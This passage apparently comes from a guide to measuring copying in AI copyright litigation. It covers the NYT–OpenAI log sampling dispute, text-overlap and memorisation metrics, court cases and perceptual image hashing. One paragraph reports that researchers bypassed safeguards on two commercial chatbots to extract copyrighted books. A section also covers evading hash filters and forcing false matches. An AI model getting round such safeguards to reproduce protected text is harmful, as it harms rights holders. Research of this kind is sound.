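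In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, some of them after the May 2025 order, and compressed tens of billions more into a form it could not search. They say OpenAI claimed for two years that it had no practical way to search its logs for their articles, although it had already built tools to do so. They also accuse OpenAI of spoiling the sample. OpenAI had replaced over a million of the chosen conversations because of deletions, and it replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10 per cent of the sample, but their figures add up to roughly 1.7 million conversations, which is closer to 9 per cent.

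OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called that version "unusable". OpenAI delivered a cleaner one in January, a week before fact discovery ended.

OpenAI replied to the news outlets' sanctions motion in August. It called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and pointed to hundreds of hours and millions of dollars spent on discovery (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also described the conduct at issue as routine discovery practice (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). OpenAI accuses the Times of deleting evidence of Times employees' use of OpenAI's models.

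OpenAI had set up computers for the publishers to inspect its training data, and in November 2024 the publishers reported that its engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of them. OpenAI says that the Times had requested a change of settings, which wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive, and that no actual data was lost. A list of file hashes kept somewhere else would have shown whether anything was missing.

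### What 24 in 20 million means

Dividing the 24 verbatim instances by the 20 million conversations gives 0.0000012, which is 1.2 per million or 0.00012 per cent.

A different random sample of the same size would probably have given a slightly different count, and a 95 per cent interval shows how much the count could vary by chance alone. Rare, independent events are usually modelled with the Poisson distribution. Under that model, samples averaging 15.4 instances would contain 24 or more only 2.5 per cent of the time, and samples averaging 35.7 would contain 24 or fewer equally rarely. Dividing both limits by 20 million gives an interval of about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The interval should be somewhat wider if several of the 24 came from one persistent user, since those would not be independent.

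This calculation is correct for a random draw from a fixed collection of conversations. The parties disagree about whether the sample was drawn that way. A larger sample with the same faults would narrow the interval without correcting those faults.

The deleted logs are the most serious gap. If the 1.7 million conversations that OpenAI replaced had contained copying at the same rate as the others, they would have held about 2 instances, and replacing them would have done no harm. If their rate had been, for illustration, ten times higher, they would have held about 21, and the full sample would have shown about 43 instances, or 2.1 per million. That rate is outside the interval, and it leaves out the billions of deleted conversations that could never have been selected. People delete chats for many reasons, and the deleted ones may have been ordinary. But Stein thought the opposite inference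 permissible, and by the publishers' account OpenAI says it can't recover what it deleted.

The publishers make a related complaint about web browsing. Their expert thinks the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web, and the other 88 million logs contain none.

OpenAI attributes the low count partly to its safeguards, so the rate of 1.2 per million reflects the model and the safeguards together. If the sample covers the period that the publishers originally asked for, and OpenAI switched the filter on partway through, the figure averages the rates before and after the filter. Separating the two rates would require sorting the 24 instances and the 20 million conversations by date.

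The count of 24 also depends on how a match is defined. It includes only verbatim instances, so it leaves out close paraphrases, and changing the required length of a verbatim run can change the total considerably. A search for exact wording can also miss a passage when redaction masks something in the middle of it, and the publishers say that even the January version still masked some of their names and web domains.

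According to OpenAI's summary, the publishers' experts found lower rates: 0.00011 per cent for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.00002 per cent for Ziff Davis, 0.000008 per cent for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002 per cent for The Intercept. These come from separate analyses for separate publishers, so none is an alternative to the total of 24. They can't all refer to the sample of 20 million conversations, because 0.000002 per cent of 20 million is less than one.

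The marketing trade site PPC Land found another count in OpenAI's September brief. The opening reports of the two sides' experts listed 68 alleged instances from 108 million conversations, apparently the original sample plus the 88 million. That is about 0.6 per million, half the rate in the sample. One would expect a higher rate, since most of the 108 million conversations date from before the filter. The absence of browsing from the older logs may explain part of the difference, or the experts may have searched the two collections differently.

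OpenAI's choice of denominator also makes the rate look small. If more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million conversations are irrelevant to the infringement claims, fewer than 2,000 are relevant, and 24 is more than 1 per cent of those. The right denominator depends on what the court wants to know. The full 20 million is suitable for measuring how much of ChatGPT's use consists of copying articles. The smaller group is closer to what a publisher needs if it wants to know what happens when somebody asks about its articles, although the result would depend heavily on how the lawyers decided which conversations were relevant.

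### Where the New York case stands

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose, and to tell the jury to accept that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. Under Rule 37(e) of the federal civil procedure rules, if a court finds that a party lost electronic evidence it should have kept and that the loss prejudiced the other side, it may order only what is needed to cure that prejudice. The court may presume that the lost material was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. The publishers argue that OpenAI's statements about its search tools show that intent. They also invoke the court's power to punish violations of its orders, which doesn't require them to prove intent.

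That motion was still pending in September 2026, when both sides asked Stein for judgment without a trial. PPC Land reports that the publishers held back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs because they consider them premature until the court rules on sanctions. In October, OpenAI repeated its count of 24, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. He had not yet decided whether training on the articles was fair use when Hendrix (2026) described the case five days later in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The sanctions dispute also appears to be unresolved. If the publishers win it, OpenAI could lose the right to use its figure of 24 in 20 million, but the publishers want to keep the right to show a jury individual conversations from the same sample.

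## Measuring how much text was copied

Every measurement of copied text, including OpenAI's count of 24 verbatim instances, depends on what counts as a match. Marlow's dispute is about pictures, so suppose she has also written a 100,000-word novel and suspects that a chatbot reproduces parts of it. Her expert has the novel, a long output from the chatbot, and software that compares the two word by word.

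### Four measures of overlap

Take a 150-word passage that the chatbot has copied from the novel with one word changed in the middle. The expert could count shared sequences of n words, for whatever n she chooses:

overlap = (n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the novel) ÷ (all n-word sequences in the output)

A 150-word passage contains 146 sequences of five words. Changing one word near the middle alters five of them and leaves 141 matching, an overlap of 97 per cent. This measure tolerates small changes and rearranged paragraphs, but with short sequences it also picks up common phrases.

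The longest common substring is the longest run of consecutive words that both texts share. Here it is 75 words, because the changed word cuts the passage in half. A jury can easily understand this number. But anyone can shorten the run by altering a few words, and the measure ignores every copied passage except the longest.

Edit distance is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For this passage it is 1. The measure works well for comparing two versions of the same passage but badly for comparing a passage with a whole book, because turning 150 words into a 100,000-word novel takes at least 99,850 insertions, even if all 150 words were copied exactly.

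Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, designed a measure called near-verbatim recall for long outputs that reproduce a book with small errors. Their software finds the longest shared run, then searches the text on either side of it for more, and ends with a list of runs in the order of the book. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two unmatched words separate them in either text, and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. At both stages the gaps in the two texts must have nearly the same length, so that the software doesn't stitch unrelated passages together. The result is a simple fraction:

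near-verbatim recall = (matched words in the surviving runs) ÷ (words in the book)

The altered passage adds 149 words to the numerator, because the software joins its two halves but doesn't count the changed word. The measure tends to underestimate copying, since it can miss passages that the chatbot reproduces out of order and counts a repeated passage only once.

### What a lower minimum does

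Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot's output shares one run of 150 words with Marlow's novel, another of 60 words, and 1,000 separate four-word phrases such as "at the end of" and "for the first time". Her expert can get very different percentages from the same comparison.

| Shortest run that counts | Words counted | Share of the novel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 4,210 | 4.21% |
| 50 words | 210 | 0.21% |
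| 100 words | 150 | 0.15% |

The copying looks twenty times larger with a four-word minimum than with a 50-word minimum, and the whole difference is ordinary English phrases. The expert can show this by comparing the output with a novel that the chatbot can't have seen, where she would probably find hundreds of matches at four words and none at 50. As with the hash threshold, she should fix the minimum in advance and also report the results at other minimums.

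A minimum of 50 words rules out coincidence by a wide margin. Even if a writer working independently had a 50% chance, at every word, of choosing the same next word as Marlow, the writer would match a given run of 60 words only about once in a billion billion tries. The real chance would be far lower. The software can look for a match at 100,000 places in the novel, which raises the chance under the 50% assumption to about one in ten trillion. Under the same assumption, a four-word match would have a one in 16 chance at any single place, so a long novel would contain many by coincidence.

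Even a long match may come from a common source, such as the Bible or a standard copyright notice, or the chatbot may have taken the passage from a web page or the user's own message. Once the expert has ruled these out, the remaining explanation is that the passage was in the training data and the model retained it. Even then, the expert can't tell from the match whether the developer had the whole novel or only a website that quoted it. So Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the matching text was in the training data, except where they recovered a whole book.

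### How likely a model is to produce a passage

With an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters the developer has published, an expert can measure copying without collecting any outputs. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the units that models read and write, usually words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and 50 of them make about 38 English words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

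p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each term is the probability of the correct token, given everything before it. The product shrinks quickly, so even if the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a 90 per cent chance, p is only about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable when p was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in a thousand attempts, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. Ordinary prose can nearly always continue in several ways, so the average rarely stays that high over 50 tokens unless the model has memorised the passage.

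The researchers moved along each book ten characters at a time and computed p at every step. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extractable continuation. The study covered 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have trained on. The researchers picked 100 of the books at random, and the other 100 included popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

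Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but the exceptions were striking, as these results for two books show. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | Coverage at p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
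| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |

At the 0.1 per cent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* reached about 96 per cent. The researchers also got the model to write out nearly the whole book from its first few words, and the result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means an exact match. They call this an extreme case. High coverage alone doesn't imply that a model can do this, because a model that can complete every short passage might still diverge from the text over a chapter.

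An average can hide how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A company and an author could therefore both cite accurate figures that give very different impressions of the same model. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, since a court would need a separate measurement for each book and model.

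The result also depends on how much text the expert gives the model. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5 per cent with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80 per cent with 800. An expert who reports coverage should therefore state the context length as well as the threshold.

### The controls behind the threshold

A careful opponent would not accept an assumption of even odds at every word, because a language model doesn't choose words at random. It learns to write probable sentences, so its outputs resemble existing prose more often than random text would. Only a negative control can show how often this resemblance leads to a false match.

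In one control test, Cooper and colleagues applied the method to Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the method flagged only a few famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources. In the other test, they applied the method to Llama models and four books published in 2025, after training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. In one of these books, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion, a ten-trillionth of what the method requires.

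These controls support the 0.1 per cent threshold better than any calculation could. They also show that the method's most likely false alarms are quotations and boilerplate that the plaintiff didn't write. Marlow's expert should remove these passages from her count before the other side points them out.

### What commercial chatbots reproduced

Outsiders can't normally read a commercial chatbot's probabilities for every token, so Ahmed and colleagues measured its outputs. In August and September 2025 they tested four models on 13 books, 11 of them still under US copyright. They report the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered, along with the longest near-verbatim run:

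| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The study does not rank the models. The researchers used different settings for each and mostly report the run that recovered the most text. The figures therefore show how much text a determined tester could recover, not how much ordinary users receive. All four models have successors, which may behave differently.

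The researchers recovered 10 per cent or less of most of the copyrighted books, but a small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words. A report that gives only the percentage, or only the longest run, omits information a court would want.

GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the first chapter, and the rest of the book might still be in the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 reproduced text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked. That difference could affect who is liable. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger if simple requests produce copies than if a plaintiff's lawyer needs thousands of attempts.

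The study's negative control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. As expected, none of the models could continue its opening. The study ran the full measurement only when a model had continued the opening, so the control never tested the 100-word minimum. None of the models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel from Books3, either. Failure to extract a book is therefore weak evidence that the developer never used it.

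### Copying that these measures miss

Overlap measures detect shared wording, so they miss paraphrases, summaries, translations, and plots or characters described in new words.

When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, its near-verbatim recall was exactly zero. Yet the model wrote a scene with names and events from the book's opening, in which a pale, gaunt figure emerges from the trees and the young knight Ser Waymar faces the Others alone in the snow. In the lines that the study prints side by side, the longest shared run is five words. The researchers noticed this kind of overlap in content with every book and model, but did not try to measure it.

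Such text might still infringe, since a novel's protection isn't limited to its wording. *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test in weighing AI output* (Whitford, 2026) reports that judges have kept substantial similarity as the test for claims about AI outputs. A score of zero therefore can't show that the text doesn't infringe. If Marlow's complaint is that the chatbot wrote a sequel about her heron, counting words is the wrong method.

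### Testing whether a book was in the training data

When an expert finds no long match, a plaintiff may turn to a membership test, a statistical test of whether a text was in a model's training data. Many of these tests use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens. A passage with a mean probability of 87 per cent has a perplexity of about 1.15, and one with a mean of 20 per cent has a perplexity of 5. An unusually low perplexity suggests that the text was in the training data.

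A model may predict a novel's text well because the prose is formulaic, or because reviews and fan sites quoted the novel at length. The expert also needs a reference population of similar books that were certainly not in the training data, which is hard to assemble when the developer keeps the data secret. New books are the obvious candidates, but they mention new people and events, so a test that separates them from older books may be detecting their date instead of whether the model was trained on them.

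Suppose a test flags 60 per cent of the novels in a model's training data and 5 per cent of comparable novels outside it (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio of a flag is 12. If 30 per cent of comparable novels were in the data, about one flagged novel in six would be a mistake. A flag is useful evidence, and might persuade a judge to order the company to disclose more. A 150-word match with a passage that appears nowhere else is far stronger evidence, because it has few other explanations and the expert can check for them.

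A successful membership test also proves less than a long match, because it may show that a developer used a book for training but not that the model reproduces the book in its outputs. A long match can support both accusations. Neither method can prove that a book was absent from the training data. For example, Books3 contained *Sandman Slim*, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of it.

### Fifty tokens in *Kadrey v. Meta*

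Kadrey and 12 other authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Judge Vince Chhabria relied on measurements of how much text Llama could reproduce to reject one of their arguments, that Llama harmed sales by reproducing their work. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models repeat their training data, and got no more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60 per cent of tests, using the Llama model most prone to repetition. She conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria contrasted this with an earlier case about Google Books, in which a court found fair use even though readers could see snippets adding up to as much as 16 per cent of a book.

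The comparison mixes the length of a run (50 tokens) with a share of a book (16 per cent). A model could produce no more than 50 tokens at a time and still reveal most of a book over many requests. Fifty tokens is also the standard length for tests of this kind, so if the experts used the standard test, the 50-token limit may come from its design.

Coverage would have given the court a share of each book to compare. Cooper and colleagues, one of whom, Mark Lemley, had been among Meta's lawyers in the case, found very little memorisation of most of the plaintiffs' books. The exception was Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. When they supplied enough context, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of it. Coates might therefore have had a better argument than his fellow plaintiffs. But Chhabria was asking whether people would read Llama's outputs instead of buying the books, and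 nobody would do that if they had to type in half of a book to get the other half.

Meta won on fair use in June 2025. Judge Chhabria stressed that the ruling bound only the 13 authors who had sued, who he said had "made the wrong arguments". A separate claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them remained in the case.

### Fifteen words in *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of each song with web search switched off and compared the answers with the originals. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich regional court LG München I found that the comparison was enough to prove the models had memorised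 the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the matches to be chance. The court also held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under German copyright law.

OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs. It offered as proof a puzzle of 13 questions whose one-word answers, strung together, produced lines from two of the songs. The court thought the puzzle helped GEMA, because it was so unlike GEMA's simple requests. The judges also said that where the training data are unknown, experts can use perplexity and related measures to examine how certain a model is of its output. The court did not need that analysis in this case.

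Some of the passages were very short. ChatGPT had reproduced a 25-word chorus from "36 Grad" and four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", 15 words in all, and had invented other parts of both songs. The court held that each excerpt was protected on its own and still recognisable. Near-verbatim recall would have been zero for both. A minimum of 50 or 100 words guards against coincidence when an expert has only the two texts. In Munich, the admitted training and the requests for songs by title already guarded against coincidence, so the court could consider much shorter passages. An expert who applies a minimum length taken from research to lyrics or poems could miss the infringing part.

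OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered a company to stop copying five musical works and the chorus of a sixth to train a music generator.

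## Matching images with perceptual hashes

Marlow's own dispute is about two pictures, so there are no words to count. The cryptographic hashes that protect her expert's saved files can't measure how similar the pictures look either. SHA-256, a common one, turns any file into a string of 256 bits, and changing a single pixel changes about half of them, however little the picture's appearance changes. Even saving a picture again as a JPEG can produce a completely different hash.

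A perceptual hash gives similar strings to pictures that look similar. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, whose rules now cover hash matching, notes in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) that no known perceptual hash is free of false matches and missed ones.

### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

Facebook published its perceptual hash, PDQ, in 2019, and anyone can run the code or inspect it. The software works in four steps:

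1. It converts the picture to greyscale, keeping only how bright each point is.
2. It blurs the picture and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels.
3. It applies a frequency transform, which describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad to fine. It keeps the strengths of 256 broad patterns, in a grid of 16 by 16.
4. It finds the median of the 256 strengths and writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

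The hash records the broad arrangement of light and dark. The first three steps discard colour and fine detail, so changing a yellow raincoat to a grey one of the same brightness barely changes the hash, and Marlow's brushwork leaves almost no trace in it. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, which is low when the picture has too few features for its hash to be reliable.

To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions where they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110100 and 10011100 differ in two positions, so their distance is 2. PDQ's documentation, as quoted in pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), recommends treating two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer of the 256 bits. Other users set the threshold at 30, which makes almost no difference because two hashes rarely differ in exactly 31 bits. The cut-off for setting each bit is the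 median, so a hash normally has as many 1s as 0s, and two such hashes can differ only in an even number of positions.

Two other perceptual hashes, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, appear often in the research. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft has never published the full design. According to *Squint Hard Enough*, in which Prokos, Fendley and colleagues piece together the design from public descriptions, PhotoDNA shrinks a picture, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and measures the edges in each. Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, uses a neural network to produce a 96-bit hash. Published tests of it rely on a copy that outsiders extracted from iPhone software.

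PDQ would be the easiest of the three to defend in court, because the shop's expert could repeat every step. Marlow's expert probably couldn't use PhotoDNA. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, left PhotoDNA out of their benchmark because its licence covers only child-safety work.

### Coin flips and real pictures

How likely is it that two unrelated pictures match by accident? Suppose each bit of each hash were an independent coin flip. Two unrelated PDQ hashes would then differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The chance that they differ in 31 or fewer is

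P = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] ÷ 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸

where C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. That is about one in 10³⁷. If somebody compared a trillion pictures with a trillion others, the chance of even one accidental match would still be less than one in ten trillion.

That number is wrong for real pictures. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs. The PDQ distances had a mean of 128 bits and a standard deviation of 8.2, almost exactly what coin flips would produce. But if the bits were coin flips, the closest of 50 million pairs would differ in about 84 bits, and the closest pair in the study differed in only 10.

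That pair may have been two versions of the same photograph, because the researchers had removed only exact duplicates from the collection. Kazempourradi and colleagues had the same problem with a catalogue of product photographs. Of the 2,000 pictures that were supposed to have no match, they discarded 486 that turned out to be copies of others, but near-copies still caused most of the remaining false matches. Anyone who measures a false positive rate has to look at the flagged pairs, because some may be true matches.

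Other accidental matches clearly involve unrelated pictures. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a large collection of images for training generators, used pHash, a 64-bit relative of PDQ. It shows groups of unrelated pictures whose hashes differ in a single bit. If each bit were a coin flip, that would happen about once in 280 quadrillion pairs. One group consists of horizontal stripes, and another has small objects on plain backgrounds, including a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug. Ofcom reproduces two different, unmanipulated pictures with identical NeuralHashes. If those bits were coin flips, one such pair would be likely only in a collection of some 400 trillion pictures.

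The coin-flip assumption fails because pictures have a lot in common. Photographers and illustrators often put one subject in the middle of a pale background, and a hash that records only broad light and dark gives such pictures similar bits. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) found that some bits leaned towards 1 or 0 within their collections, especially in a set of images from police investigations. They had expected some bias because pictures of one type share features, as passport photographs do. Adding the same black border to every photograph had a similar effect in McKeown and Buchanan's tests, reducing the average distance between unrelated pictures from 31 to 27 of pHash's 64 bits.

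Marlow's expert also uses a 64-bit hash, with a threshold of 10 bits. If each bit were a coin flip, an unrelated picture would fall within that threshold about once in 100 million comparisons. In the invented figures given earlier for her case, the software flagged 15 of 5,000 unrelated heron pictures, about 300,000 times the calculated rate. The calculated rate would be useless to her, and the shop's lawyer could refute it with two pictures of stripes. The expert has to measure the false match rate on real pictures that share the layout in dispute.

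### Cropping, rotation and compression

McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 photographs and compared each altered copy with its original. The table gives the average share of hash bits that changed. PDQ's threshold of 31 bits is about 12 per cent of its hash.

| Edit | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Enlargement to 150% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Thumbnail, 96 pixels | 7.2% | 8.1% |
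| Small visible logo in a corner | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping 5% from every side | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Added black border | 39.5% | 7.6% |
| Mirroring | 49.8% | 28.2% |

PDQ handles compression and resizing very well. It fails on a modest crop that most people wouldn't notice, and the hash of a mirrored copy is about as far from the original's hash as an unrelated picture's would be. Dalins and colleagues saw the same pattern in 225,887 police images at a threshold of 30. PDQ matched 99.96 per cent of copies converted to another file format, but missed just over half of copies with a large opaque logo added. Matching became unreliable once a crop reached about 5 per cent of the picture or a rotation reached about 5 degrees.

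Prokos and colleagues report the opposite result for cropping. In their tests, PDQ matched 99 per cent of copies that had lost 70 or 80 per cent of the picture, but only about a third of the copies in one set of compressed JPEGs. They used 157 original pictures and a much looser threshold of 90 bits. The loose threshold might explain some of the success with crops, but not the failure with compression, and the two larger studies are more convincing.

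For harder edits, McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, measured how often an altered copy scored closer to its original than an unrelated picture did. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. PDQ scored 0.502 on pictures rotated by 15 degrees and 0.527 on pictures with a quarter cropped from the top and left, while NeuralHash scored 0.988 and 0.996. On mirrored pictures, PDQ scored 0.515 using the Hamming distance, but 1.000 when McKeown compared the same hashes by a method that takes account of where the differing bits fall. An expert should therefore state both which hash she used and how she compared the hashes. The standard PDQ software can also handle mirrored pictures by hashing all eight mirrored and quarter-turned versions of a picture and taking the closest, but this gives an unrelated picture eight chances to match.

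Even an invisible change to a picture can stop its perceptual hash from matching. Kazempourradi and colleagues added hidden watermarks to pictures and recomputed the ISCC Image-Code, a hash that is part of an international standard. For 62 per cent of the pictures, the watermark alone moved the hash past its match threshold.

A single detection rate doesn't show how much detection depends on the kind of edit. Marlow's expert detected 340 of her 400 test copies, but she chose the mixture of edits herself. With PDQ, she could have come close to 100 per cent by only compressing the copies, or close to zero by mirroring them all. She should report a rate for each kind of edit. The important one for Marlow is a photograph of a printed poster, which is likely to be tilted and to include some of the wall. The expert can straighten and trim the photograph before hashing it if she treats the reference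 pictures the same way and keeps the original photograph.

### Deliberate evasion and forced matches

These hashes were designed for ordinary file handling, not for opponents. An opponent might alter a copy so that it no longer matches its original (evasion), or alter an unrelated picture so that it matches a chosen target (a forced match).

Published success rates for evading perceptual hashes vary widely. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tested 100 images and limited the visible damage and the number of attempts. Their best evasion rates were 1 per cent against PDQ, 28 per cent against NeuralHash and 92 per cent against PhotoDNA. Earlier studies that they cite reached 73 per cent against PDQ and 90 per cent against PhotoDNA, with far more attempts. The 1 per cent figure probably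 overstates PDQ's robustness. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion only if at least 30 per cent of the bits changed (77 bits for PDQ), but a copy escapes a matching threshold of 31 bits when 32 change.

Madden and colleagues did not force any matches within 10 per cent of the target's bits for any of the three hashes. Prokos and colleagues forced PDQ matches for all 30 pairs they tried at their loose threshold of 90 bits, but closer matches obviously damaged the pictures. They forced PhotoDNA matches for only 17 of 30 pairs in the main test, but the altered pictures stayed fairly clean even when the match was close. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite forced NeuralHash matches that used changes too small to see.

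Forced matches are a serious danger when software acts on matches without anyone looking at the pictures. They matter less at a trial, where the jury can see that the pictures are different. Evasion is the more realistic worry for Marlow, since a seller has a reason to try to get copies past a marketplace's filter. If two pictures look the same to everyone in the courtroom but their hashes are far apart, the hashes don't help the shop much.

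### What a match proves

*Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, describes matching as a way to answer the question "Have I seen this image, audio, or video before?" A close match that someone has checked by eye is good evidence that two files are near-copies of one image, but it doesn't show that two pictures share a subject, a style or an author. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

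A match doesn't show who copied whom, because the distance is the same in both directions. It also doesn't rule out a common source. Finding no match is weak evidence if the search was incomplete. *Dataset Collections* (2026) used a perceptual hash to look for duplicates among 3D medical images, but its fast approximate search can miss copies that a full comparison would catch.

The poster is 9 bits from Marlow's page, which is inside the threshold, but one picture shows a railway station and the other a library, so they can't be near-copies in every detail. Most likely, the score means that they share an arrangement of light and dark, which the freelancer might have traced or arrived at independently. The expert should lay one picture over the other and check whether the outlines of the heron coincide. If they do, that would be much better evidence of tracing than the score.

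### Hashes and generated pictures

A perceptual hash is useful when a generator reproduces a training picture almost exactly. The software is fast and needs little computing power, so it can check many thousands of outputs, and a person then has to look only at the few it flags.

A hash can also help with the AI-origin claim if the generator's company keeps hashes of the pictures it produces. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes a system that uses stored hashes to help identify generated pictures later. If the poster matched an entry from March 2026, the freelancer would struggle to explain his file from October 2023. The company would have to show that the entry records an output and not a picture that a user uploaded. Such a search finds only pictures whose hashes are stored, and a larger store gives more chances of a false match.

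Perceptual hashes don't help with the more common complaint about generators, that they draw a recognisable character in a new picture. Suppose the generator had drawn Marlow's heron from behind, wading in the other direction, with the same raincoat and the same broken umbrella under its wing. A child who owned the book would recognise the bird at once, and a court might find that the picture infringes. Yet its PDQ hash could easily be 120 bits from that of every page of the book, about as far as the hash of an unrelated photograph. The expert could truthfully report that she found no near-copy, but this result would not support a claim that the pictures are dissimilar.

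## Measuring image similarity with embeddings

A perceptual hash misses Marlow's heron when a generator redraws it from behind, because the hash records little more than where a picture is light and dark. An embedding may catch it, since the model that computes the embedding has learned from many pictures and can give two drawings of the same odd bird similar lists of numbers even if no part of one lines up with the other. But two embeddings can be close for many reasons, and only some of them matter under copyright law.

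### Cosine similarity

Experts usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity. They treat each list of numbers as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The bottom is the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together.

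Suppose a model described each picture with only two numbers, and gave Marlow's page (4, 3) and the poster (3, 4). Drawn as arrows from (0, 0), both have length 5. Their dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The arrows are about 16 degrees apart. A photograph of a motorbike at (3, −4) would score 0 against Marlow's page, because the two arrows are at a right angle. A picture at (8, 6) would score 1 against the page, because its arrow points in the same direction and length doesn't affect the score.

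Real embeddings are much longer. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* uses a version of CLIP, a widely used embedding model, that produces 1,024 numbers per picture, and an expert can't tell a jury what any one of them stands for. With real models, even unrelated pictures usually score well above 0, so a similarity of 0.85 doesn't mean two pictures are 85 per cent alike.

### What each measure responds to

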